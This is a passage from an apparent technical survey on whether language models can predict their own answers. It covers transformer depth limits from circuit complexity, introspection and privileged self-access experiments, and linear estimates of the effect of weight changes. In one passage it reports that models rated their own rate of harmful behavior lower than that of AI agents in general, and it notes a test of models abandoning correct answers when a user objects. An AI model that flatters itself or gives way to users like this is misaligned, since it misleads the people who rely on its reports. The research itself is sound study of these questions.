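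| 4. The answer of a copy after a stated training run | Only if the answer stays the same or changes in a known way | Only if the habit survives the training | If the training data make the effect obvious |

For target 2, a model's answer may be determined before it writes out its reasoning. Ashok and May trained classifiers to predict the answer that Llama 3.1-8B would reach after a written explanation, and skipped the explanation whenever the classifier was confident. Across 27 sets of classification questions, this eliminated an average of 65 percent of the forward passes and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. When the reasoning does determine the answer, shared machinery cannot supply the answer before the reasoning is written.

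For target 4, the prompt may contain enough information for a good guess. If 450 of the 500 customer-service replies open with an apology, a network can predict that the trained copy will apologize for a late parcel, without computing any weight updates. The replies contain no such evidence about whether the same training would change the copy's answers about Australian geography.

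## Does limited depth bind in models of realistic size?

When a model's answer depends on reasoning it writes out first, a network predicting that answer in one forward pass has to do so without writing out the reasoning. Proofs about circuits show that, if a standard conjecture holds, for some tasks no fixed number of layers is enough. But these proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, while a real model has dozens of layers and reads texts of limited length.

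### What a fixed number of layers can compute

As Merrill and Sabharwal proved, a threshold circuit can reproduce any transformer at a depth that depends only on the number of layers, so one forward pass can compute only what TC0 circuits can. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, give the assumptions behind the theorem. For an input of n tokens, they are:

- The number of layers stays the same however large n becomes.
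- The length of the whole text, including any filler, grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
- The network stores each number with at most some constant times log n bits.

The result depends on numerical precision. With log n bits, a network can average over n positions accurately enough to count how many hold a 1, which is what simulating a majority gate requires. If the number of bits stays constant as the text grows, the network cannot count this way, and one forward pass can compute only functions in a smaller class, AC0.

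| Class | Circuits of polynomial size with | A task it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth and no majority gates | Adding two long numbers |
| TC0 | Constant depth and majority gates | Parity, or whether the number of 1s is odd |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n and two inputs per gate | Combining a list of permutations of five objects |

Each class contains the one above it. AC0 is smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuit computes parity.

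Some tasks that look serial can be done in parallel. People add long numbers one column at a time, carrying as they go, but a circuit can work out all the carries at once. A carry reaches a column if some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and the circuit can check all these possibilities in parallel. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, list multi-digit addition among the tasks that transformers of fixed depth cannot do, but this does not follow from the TC0 limit.

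A better candidate for a serial task is the earlier example of five cups and a list of swaps. Mathematicians call the task of finding the single permutation that results from applying a list of permutations in order a word problem. Combining neighboring permutations in pairs reduces a list of n permutations to one in about log n rounds, so the task is in NC1. Barrington proved in 1989 that every problem in NC1 translates into a word problem for A5, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. If TC0 circuits could solve the A5 word problem, TC0 would equal NC1.

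Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but He and colleagues still listed the question as open in September 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an OpenAI model as of October 7, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none with a title about separating the two classes. The question may be settled soon. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that by November 25 OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply.

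### The objection that a real model is finite

Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists let a transformer read inputs of any length, as they do with finite automata, although real context windows have a fixed size, such as 256,000 tokens. Only finitely many texts fit in such a window, so a constant-depth circuit could store the answer for each in a table. The table would be impossibly large, but TC0 restricts only how a circuit's size grows with input length, not its size at any one length. The theorem therefore does not identify any task that a particular model cannot do.

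Models of realistic size need not run out of depth either. Combining a million permutations in pairs takes 20 rounds. If a network needed two layers per round, 40 layers would be enough for a list that fills a million-token window.

Some lower bounds do apply to a stated number of layers, without relying on a conjecture, but they can be very weak. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that an L-layer transformer cannot apply L functions from its prompt in succession if

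H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

where H is the number of heads per layer, d is the size of each head's vectors and p is the number of bits per number. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates when this condition holds for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 28 layers. The left side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. The prompt would therefore need at least 57,344 to the power 2^112 tokens, a number with more than 10^34 digits.

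### A limit for each number of layers

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves a limit that involves much smaller numbers. The task is to recognize strings made of a given number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as "aabbba", which has three blocks. If it must be right on strings of every length, a network with k layers can do this for k + 2 blocks but not for k + 3. Each extra layer therefore lets networks solve a task that shallower ones cannot. The proof does not depend on any conjecture about circuits.

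The proof concerns transformers that have no encoding of position and round their numbers to a fixed precision except inside attention. One layer of such a network can count the letters so far and compare the counts, but a count does not record order. Recovering the order takes counts of counts, which need more layers. Yang and colleagues assume that a program with too few layers exists, then find a set of strings on which its innermost comparisons always give the same results. Replacing those comparisons with constants removes a layer. After enough repetitions, a single layer would have to detect the order of letters, which it cannot do.

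They also trained networks of 1 to 10 layers and tested them on longer strings. The table compares accuracy at the predicted limit with accuracy one block beyond it.

| Layers | Blocks at the limit | Accuracy at the limit | Accuracy with one more block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% | 22% |
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 51% |
| 4 | 6 | 100% | 49% |
| 8 | 10 | 96% | 31% |

By this rule, a 100-layer network could handle 102 blocks but not 103. The rule applies only to these networks. A network that can look up the letter before each position could handle any number of blocks with only a couple of layers, by counting the changes from one letter to the other. Yang and colleagues prove that networks with common position encodings also gain from every extra layer, but how much a layer adds depends on the task and on what the network can look up.

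### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues ask how accurate a network can be, not only whether it can be perfect. They first fix a depth d and an exponent s, and consider all circuits with at most d levels and at most n^s gates. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any of these circuits C reaches on random inputs x of length n with correct answers y(x):

ceiling(d, s) = max Pr[C(x) = y(x)].

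Fixing d and s in advance excludes the lookup table, which would otherwise score 100 percent at every length. A task is serial on average if its ceiling stays below some value less than 1 for every d and s, once n is large enough. It is maximally serial if the ceiling falls to the accuracy of guessing.

| Word problem on random lists | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling for long lists |
|---|---|---|
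| Adding numbers modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| All 120 permutations of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

The last two ceilings assume a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. When all 120 permutations are allowed, a shallow circuit can count the odd ones to determine whether the result is odd or even, which halves the number of candidates. A5 has no such partial answer. The ceilings also depend on the mix of inputs. If nearly every list contains at most three permutations that change anything, a shallow circuit can find and combine them, so the ceiling for A5 is close to 1.

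The conjecture implies only that a shallow circuit fails on some lists. To show that it fails on nearly all of them, He and colleagues disguise a hard list as a random one. Between each pair of neighboring permutations, they insert a random permutation and its inverse, which cancel out. They also add a random permutation at each end. After they merge each inserted permutation with its neighbor, the new list is completely random, but anyone who knows the two permutations added at the ends can recover the original result. If a circuit did better than guessing on random lists, one could run it on many disguised versions of the same hard list and work out the answer from the pattern of its outputs.

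Three theorems follow for any transformer, however its developers trained it:

- **Necessity.** Suppose that someone replaces a model's written reasoning with text that does not depend on it, such as filler. The model's accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling, because only one pass contributes to the answer.
- **Depth.** Suppose that a shallow circuit tries to imitate the model's reasoning. The total variation distance between the imitations and the real reasoning is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. This distance is 0 if the two have identical probabilities and 1 if they never coincide.
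- **Locality.** One pass is enough to get from the finished reasoning to the answer, so a shallow circuit could read the answer there. The serial work is all in the reasoning.

The theorems also apply to latent reasoning with a fixed number of steps. They do not answer the objection about finite models, because they hold only for large enough lengths, and that threshold may depend on d and s. The proofs do not give the threshold for a 48-layer network, so only experiments can show where such a network fails.

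### Small networks trained on permutations

He and colleagues trained small transformers on word problems with up to 128 permutations. Four-layer networks that wrote the running result after each permutation solved A5 perfectly at every length. When the researchers replaced these written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5 to 1.9 percent, about the 1.7 percent expected from guessing. Networks trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer still needed the written steps. At 32 permutations, they scored 71 to 80 percent with their reasoning and about 1.7 percent without it.

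A network that has always written out its reasoning may fail without it simply because it was never trained to answer directly. He and colleagues therefore also trained networks to do so, and gave them the correct running result at every position during training.

| Layers | Permutations tracked correctly | Result on longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 | Accuracy collapses at 16 permutations |
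| 4 | About 30 | Accuracy collapses at 64 permutations |
| 8 | About 110 | Still 88.6% at 64 permutations |

In networks with two and four layers, the number tracked stayed about the same regardless of the list's length. These results are the clearest signs that depth can limit a trained network at ordinary lengths.

In other tests, networks failed before they ran out of depth. In one, they wrote down only some of the running results, so each written step had to combine at least two permutations. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing, even though four layers can combine about 30 permutations. On the group A4 × Z5, where the accuracy ceiling is 100 percent, networks without written reasoning reached only 25 percent at the longest length, because training did not find the circuit that would solve the rest.

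### Large models without their reasoning

He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights the A5 problem, described as a series of rotations of an object. The largest model scored 62 percent on four rotations and 29 percent on eight when it could reason in full. Without reasoning, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 3 percent at any length.

Limited depth does not explain this failure. Small two-layer networks could combine about eight permutations, but the Qwen3 models failed at four and did equally badly on the two groups with a ceiling of 1. More likely, nothing in their training had taught them to do the task in one pass.

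For mathematics, the researchers let reasoning models finish their reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with filler and forced an immediate answer. They tested Qwen3-32B and three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining accuracy was between 0.13 and 0.33, and was highest for the largest model. On the AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 problems and 0.69 on the 2025 problems.

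These losses show how heavily the models relied on their reasoning, but not how well the best network of the same depth could do without it. Nobody knows the ceiling of either benchmark, and the developers had trained the models to reason before answering.

Kurtulush finds a similar pattern in three models that do not reason unless asked. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.1 percent when told to answer directly and 91.1 percent when told to reason. The direct score fell steadily as problems required more successive steps, while the score with reasoning stayed roughly level. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about facts, reasoning added at most 4.6 percentage points.

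A depth limit would produce this pattern, but so would small errors that build up from step to step within a pass. Without reasoning, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 39.9 percent, better than the smaller model. It has 64 layers to the smaller model's 28, but it also has over four times as many weights, so the improvement may not come from depth. Direct answers were also allowed up to 32 tokens, so the models could use more than one pass.

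### Predicting an answer that depends on reasoning

For target 2, the Depth theorem means that one pass cannot reproduce, even approximately, the reasoning the same model would write on a serial task. If a model solves long A5 problems perfectly by reasoning, the distance between its reasoning and any shallow imitation is at least 1 − 1/60, or about 0.98, so the two could almost always be told apart.

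A predictor only has to give the final answer, but a short calculation limits that too. Let p be the fraction of problems that the model gets right by reasoning, and q the fraction on which a one-pass prediction matches the model's answer. The prediction is then correct on at least p + q − 1 of the problems. This cannot exceed the ceiling c, so

q ≤ 1 − p + c.

With p = 0.9 and c = 1/60, the prediction can match the model's answer at most 11.7 percent of the time. The better the model reasons on a serial task, the harder its answers are to predict in one pass. The limit is weak if the model is usually wrong. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong answer is easy to predict.

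On real mathematics problems, answers seem to emerge gradually. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the 2024 AIME problems, cut off its reasoning partway through, and made it answer.

| Reasoning kept | Accuracy | Problems whose correct answer already appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model had rarely computed an answer before writing it. Ashok and May found the opposite for classification questions, where the activations often revealed the answer before the model wrote any explanation.

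Shuffling the sentences of the finished reasoning changed accuracy by at most 0.045, as we would expect if the model only had to find the sentence with the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting all the reasoning, although the answer was still in the shuffled text in 33 to 45 percent of cases. He et al. attribute this drop to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. A simpler explanation is that the shuffled text no longer showed which number was the answer.

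### A nested question

Nesting can make even an easy question serial. Suppose a model would rank five flats in the order A, B, C, D, E. Someone asks what it would answer if asked to rank the flats and then move the first one to third place. At the next level, they ask what it would answer if given *that* question and then told to move the flat now in third place to fifth, and so on.

| Level | Change | Ranking |
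|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A B C D E |
| 1 | Move the first flat to third place | B C A D E |
| 2 | Move the third flat to fifth place | B C D E A |
| 3 | Move the first flat to third place | C D B E A |

If levels 1 and 2 changed places, the ranking after level 2 would be B D A E C, so the result depends on the order of the changes, not just on how often each occurs. Repeating these two changes in different orders can produce every permutation in A5. If each level instead applies a random permutation from A5, the question becomes the A5 word problem, starting from the model's own ranking. Given the same conjecture, a network of fixed depth could then do no better than guessing on long enough nests, even if it could predict its own ranking of the flats perfectly.

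Now suppose the original question is "Would you recommend flat A?" and each further level asks either "Would you answer yes to that?" or "Would you answer no to that?" Only the "no" question reverses the answer, so the network only has to find out whether the number of reversals is odd, which is the parity problem.

A shallow circuit can compute parity, which is whether the number of reversals is odd or even, for any number of levels. One gate checks whether there is at least one reversal, another whether there are at least two, and so on. The circuit then adds the results with alternating signs. Three reversals give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means odd, and four give 0, which means even. A thousand levels of negation can therefore require less depth than a few dozen reorderings. But if the network's precision stays constant as the text grows, parity is also maximally serial, and this can be proved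 without relying on a conjecture.

### Measuring how far depth reaches

To settle whether depth limits self-prediction in practice, researchers would have to measure how many levels of nesting a network can handle as its number of layers grows. The small-network results from He et al. are consistent with very different answers. Doubling the layers from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 multiplied the number of permutations tracked by about 3.7 each time. If each further doubling did the same, a 64-layer network would track about 5,600 permutations.

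If every two extra layers instead multiplied the number of permutations a network can track by 3.7, as combining them in pairs might allow, 64 layers would be enough for any list that fits in a real context window. At that rate, an 8-layer network should have tracked about 400 permutations, more than the 128 in the longest lists, but it tracked only about 110. This favors the slower growth, though three depths are too few to establish a trend, and better training might have raised the 8-layer result.

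Researchers could test this directly by training networks with 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers, but otherwise identical, to answer nested questions about their own rankings in one pass. They would then ask each network for its ranking directly, apply the changes themselves, and compare the result with the network's prediction. They would record the number of levels at which accuracy collapses. Nested negations would serve as a control, since a network that also fails on those may have learned the task badly rather than run out of depth. A collapse at a few thousand levels would mean that depth limits predictions about reasoning of ordinary length. If the collapse point grew exponentially with the number of layers, training would be the more likely obstacle in deep models.

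## Do language models know more about themselves than an outsider could work out as cheaply?

Even when a network has enough layers to predict its own answer, another network might predict that answer just as well. People have what philosophers call privileged access to some facts about themselves. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without studying their own behavior. A language model would have privileged access if being that model, rather than having more data, let it predict itself better than others can.

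### An outsider with the same budget

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a strict test. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. A model that works out facts about itself by reading its own text likewise has no advantage over another reader, although Comșa and Shanahan's looser definition counts this as introspection.

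The comparison must limit the outsider's computation because anyone who has a network's weights can rerun it and record every activation. Without that limit, an outsider could learn anything the network could report. The network has an advantage only if the outsider would need more arithmetic to be equally reliable. Song and colleagues count operations and ignore differences in hardware, so using a slower computer does not raise the outsider's total.

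The comparison also depends on what the outsider may do.

| What the outsider may do | A cheap way to predict the model's one-pass answer | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Study records of the model's behavior | Train another model on the records | One pass of the other model |
| Send the model questions | Ask the question directly | One pass |
| Read the model's activations | Apply a classifier partway through the pass | Less than one pass |

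For target 1, a model can't do better than an outsider who can send it questions. To find out the second letter of the sea animal a model would name, the outsider can tell it to name one and check the second letter. This takes no more computation than asking for a prediction, and it gives the actual answer. Read literally, the test therefore excludes all self-prediction of one-pass answers. Yet Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' experiments on such predictions as evidence of privileged access, which makes sense only if the outsider is limited to records of the model's behavior.

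The test is more useful when running the model takes a lot of computation. Finding out what a model would recommend after 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 1,000 forward passes. If the model could predict that recommendation in one pass, and no outsider could do so as reliably with the same computation, it would clearly meet the standard.

### Guessing the temperature

Song and colleagues applied their test to temperature. They had four models from OpenAI and Google write a factual, ordinary or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature.

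In a second experiment, the models also judged sentences that other models had written. They did no better than guessing, whether they were judging their own temperature or another model's.

However, temperature is an unpromising test of privileged access, because the software applies it after the network has finished its pass, so no activation in that pass depends on it. A fairer test would use something the network computes itself, such as the probability it assigns to a sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

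### A model against an outsider trained on the same facts

Binder and colleagues gave the outsider the same facts to learn from:

1. They recorded a model's answers to ordinary prompts and fine-tuned the model to predict properties of its answers, using 30,000 examples.
2. They fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first.
3. They tested both on six datasets that they had kept out of the training.

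| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the outsider's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. A shortage of examples does not explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples. The advantage was not universal, though, and for the older GPT-3.5 it was only 0.8 percentage points.

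Before the fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. GPT-4o, for example, scored 32.6 percent. If the models had privileged access, they could make little use of it until they were trained to.

Binder and colleagues also checked whether the models could predict their own probabilities. If a model names a cat 60 percent of the time, a bear 30 percent and a bat 10 percent, it should predict a 70 percent chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". On a task of this kind, training Llama 70B to predict itself reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behavior reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's top answer, so they didn't directly show how likely the alternatives were. This result is some of the best evidence that the network draws on its own computation.

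The models failed at several tasks even after training. GPT-4o could not predict the third word of its answer better than the guessing baseline. Models also could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or detect when their answers leaned toward an opinion in the prompt. The training did not consistently help them coordinate with copies of themselves.

A rival explanation for the advantage is that models predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an earlier study by Song and others found that being the same model gave no benefit beyond the effect of this similarity. Binder and colleagues' outsiders were not especially similar to their targets, since GPT-4o and Llama 70B come from different companies. A more similar outsider might have predicted the target better.

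### Predictions after further training

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts. This also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. The new training data contained no questions about hypothetical behavior, so it gave the model no examples of how to update its predictions.

On prompts where the model's behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent. It was right about its new behavior 76 percent of the time when asked about the ethical stance of its answer, but only 24.9 percent when asked for the answer's third character. Of the three routes to self-knowledge described earlier, the overall result favors shared machinery over a stored self-description, because a stored self-description would have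 kept predicting the old behavior.

This still tested target 1, since the new weights both made the predictions and produced the answers. Success at target 1 would not help the original model predict the changed copy's behavior. Binder and colleagues scored only prompts on which the behavior had changed, so an original model that always predicted its own current behavior correctly would have scored zero.

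### The layers that self-simulation would need

Binder and colleagues speculate that the models simulate their answers internally, which works only if the network reaches its answer with enough layers left to find the property. That limit would explain several of the failures. The second character of an answer usually belongs to its first token, which a single pass computes. But a model normally needs at least three passes to write the third word, and the main character's name may appear hundreds of tokens into a story.

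Researchers could also test this explanation. If models simulate themselves, their advantage over outsiders should shrink on questions with a greater "decision depth", and disappear when too few layers remain. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) defines decision depth as the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same. Researchers can find it by applying the network's last step to its activations after each layer, which shows the token the network would produce if it stopped there.

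A more recent comparison, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues asked models whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their behavior. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions like this about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

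Self-simulation could also account for this. Many of these behaviors show up over the course of a long response, and the questions are about how often they occur, so a single pass would not compute the answer. The models' size could also explain it, since GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage even on short answers. Karvonen and colleagues add that an earlier study by Li and others did find privileged access in a narrower test, where researchers had planted a hint in the prompt.

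### Habits and decision weights

Privileged access would be especially valuable for habits, because an outsider needs many trial conversations to measure them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, predicted how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objects, across nine sets of tests. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with a model's actual behavior, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no relationship.

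| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| The average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

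Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Similarity between the models doesn't explain this, since on tests of whether agents follow company policy, up to 97 percent of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Models did, however, give rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

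Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, had more success with a narrower kind of self-report. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without stating the weights, and asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing for each decision-maker. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights estimated from the fine-tuned models' choices.

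| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning them from the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training also raised the correlation for 100 new decision-makers, for whom the models had to supply the preferences themselves. It rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

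The models may produce these reports by recalling stored facts. A model that has learned "Macbeth wants high ceilings" can use that fact both to choose and to report on its choices, without examining how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues accept that the fine-tuning may have taught the models to report the right weights without introspection.

The study also didn't compare the models' reports with an outsider's estimates. Someone with the same 5,000 choices could estimate the weights with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that the researchers used to measure what the models had learned. This takes far less computation than one pass of GPT-4o and would probably be more accurate than the models' reports, since the choices followed the weights exactly. The reports would do better against estimates from an outsider who can only question the model. Plunkett and colleagues used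 50 new choices to measure the weights for each decision-maker, but only ten reports. They did not check how accurate an estimate from ten choices would be.

### Altered activations

Self-reports about something that never appears in the text are harder for an outsider to match. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested such reports by altering Claude models' activations. He recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "dust", subtracted its average activations for other words, and added the difference to its activations in a new conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts this way and asked whether it noticed one.

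Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In the successful trials, it reported the injection before it wrote the word, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text.

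In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had added the activations for "bread" before the reply. Adding them afterwards had no such effect, so the model's answer depended on its activations from before the reply. Adding the activations worked best at a layer just past the halfway point, which suggests that this ability and the one in the previous experiment use different mechanisms.

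Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that an outsider who sees only the prompt could not detect an injection, but they question whether the models detect the injection itself or just that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Lindsey's basic result had held for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, but these models often reported injected thoughts in the new trials too. Even when they were offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better.

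Singh and colleagues also reexamined studies in which models seem to read their own activations. In these studies, researchers sort texts into groups according to a model's activations, show the model some labeled examples, and have it label new texts. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers for the same task, using only the vectors that represent words before the first layer, and the classifiers matched or beat the models.

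One task concerned conflicts between what a model knows and a false statement in its prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of France". Llama 3 70B labeled 46 percent of cases correctly on one measure. A classifier that received only the two names, "France" and "Rome", scored 50 percent. The classifier needs about 100,000 operations, while the model needs about 140 billion for every token, so the model was less accurate than an outsider using far less computation. In another task, Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the texts' meaning, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of guessing the most common label.

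Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires more than a real advantage over outsiders. The model would also have to represent its own states *as* states, much as some programs can obtain a description of their own variables. This requirement matters for debates about self-awareness, but a model doesn't have to meet it to predict itself accurately and with little compute.

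### Reporting which experts a token used

Geiping trained models to report facts about their own processing that researchers can check exactly. He compares this to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Most of his questions concern mixture-of-experts models, whose alternative feed-forward blocks are called experts. A typical question is which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In a layer with 256 experts, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

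Geiping trained the model on answers that were correct for its current weights, recording them during each training pass. He also made examples count less if a simple table of each token's usual expert would get them right. Models from four families learned to answer questions about their experts with some success. The main model also learned to report other facts, such as which token it had ranked second, but not what share of the routing weight the leading expert had received.

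When training changed the correct answer to a question, the models mostly gave the new answer. As in Binder and colleagues' experiment, each report described the same weights that produced it.

Geiping also tested a case in which even an outsider with the weights cannot be sure of the answer. Rounding differs slightly depending on whether the computer processes a text alone or with others. When two experts are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, even though the text and weights are the same. The models usually named one of the two experts but could only guess which had ranked first. An outsider who reran the model up to layer 17 could do as well. The models may be working out their likely routing from the text rather than reading a record of what happened. But near-ties are also extremely hard, and Geiping did not train a second model on the same questions for comparison.

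### The comparison that would decide

The studies support narrow privileged access. After special training, some capable models predict their own short answers better than an unrelated model given the same data. There is little sign of this advantage for long answers or general habits. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. None of these experiments tested whether a model could predict a copy of itself with different weights.

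A decisive experiment needs a better outsider. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes, for its own setting, training a different model to predict the same responses. The best candidate would be a model with the same architecture and training data as the target but different random starting weights. It would be very similar to the target, about as capable, and would use the same amount of compute per forward pass. Researchers would train both models on records of the target's behavior, then score their predictions only on new questions that the two models themselves answer differently.

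The questions should include short answers, answers after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and rates of behavior over many conversations. If the target did better than its twin only on short answers, self-simulation would be the likely reason, and an outsider could do as well by asking the target directly. If it also did better on the other two, it would have information that an outsider would need far more compute to get by running it. Small twins would take little compute to train, but Binder and colleagues found a clear advantage only in their more capable models, so a negative result with small twins would not rule out an advantage in more capable ones.

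The researchers could extend the test to target 3 by fine-tuning a copy of the target model and describing the change to both the target model and its twin. If the target model predicted the copy's behavior no better than the twin did, its knowledge of itself would not help it predict a modified version.

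## Can the effect of a weight change be estimated for less than the cost of running the changed network?

A developer can find out how a modified copy would answer a question by making the copy and running it. The developer can also use calculus to estimate the answer, by working out how sensitive the original network's answer is to each weight and adding up the effects of the changes. If this took far less computation than running the copy, the argument against self-simulation would lose its premise that no shortcut exists, at least for small changes.

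### The linear estimate

Suppose someone asks a network for the capital of Australia, and let f be its score for "Canberra" minus its score for "Sydney". The network prefers Canberra as long as f is positive. If weight number i changes by a small amount Δᵢ, f changes by about gᵢΔᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope of f with respect to that weight. The list of all N slopes is the gradient. Adding up the effects gives the linear estimate:

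f(w + Δ) ≈ f(w) + g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + g_NΔ_N.

The sum after f(w) is the dot product of the gradient and the weight change.

A network with two weights shows where the error comes from. Let f = w₁ × w₂, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so f is 6 and its slopes are 3 with respect to w₁ and 2 with respect to w₂. If both weights rise by 0.1, the estimate is 6.5 and the true value is 6.51. If both rise by 1, the estimate is 11 and the true value is 12. The estimate leaves out the product of the two changes, so making both changes ten times as large makes the error a hundred times as large.

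*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) compares the estimated and actual effects of weight changes in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. For 100 factual items, the researchers changed the weights of layer 10 in the direction of the gradient and measured the change in one token's score. When the total length of the weight change was 0.0001 or less, the estimates explained over 99 percent of the variation and were about the right size, but at a length of 0.1 they were no longer accurate.

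Fine-tuning can move the weights further. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured distances of 0.96 and 2.52 in two cases, though distances in different networks are not strictly comparable. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, to judge whether sentences are grammatical and whether reviews are positive. They then compared its predictions with those of a linearized counterpart using KL divergence, which is 0 when two predictions are identical and 0.69 when one is certain and the other gives even odds. The divergence was 0.21 for grammar and 0.54 for reviews. A strong penalty on moving the weights reduced these figures to 0.11 and 0.32, but it also lowered accuracy by 5.1 and 2.3 percentage points.

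### What the estimate costs

Running the changed network on a question of T tokens takes about 2NT operations. Computing the gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the original network, or 6NT operations. The dot product takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. For a single change, the estimate therefore takes over three times as much arithmetic as the run it replaces. Even if the gradient has already been computed, the dot product takes as much arithmetic as running the changed network on one token.

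The estimate saves computation if the same gradient is reused for several weight changes, which is possible because the gradient depends on the question but not on the change. For k different changes, the estimates take 6NT + 2Nk operations, while running the changed networks takes 2NTk. With a 20-token question (T = 20), the estimates take fewer operations when there are at least four changes, and about a twentieth as many when the number of changes is very large.

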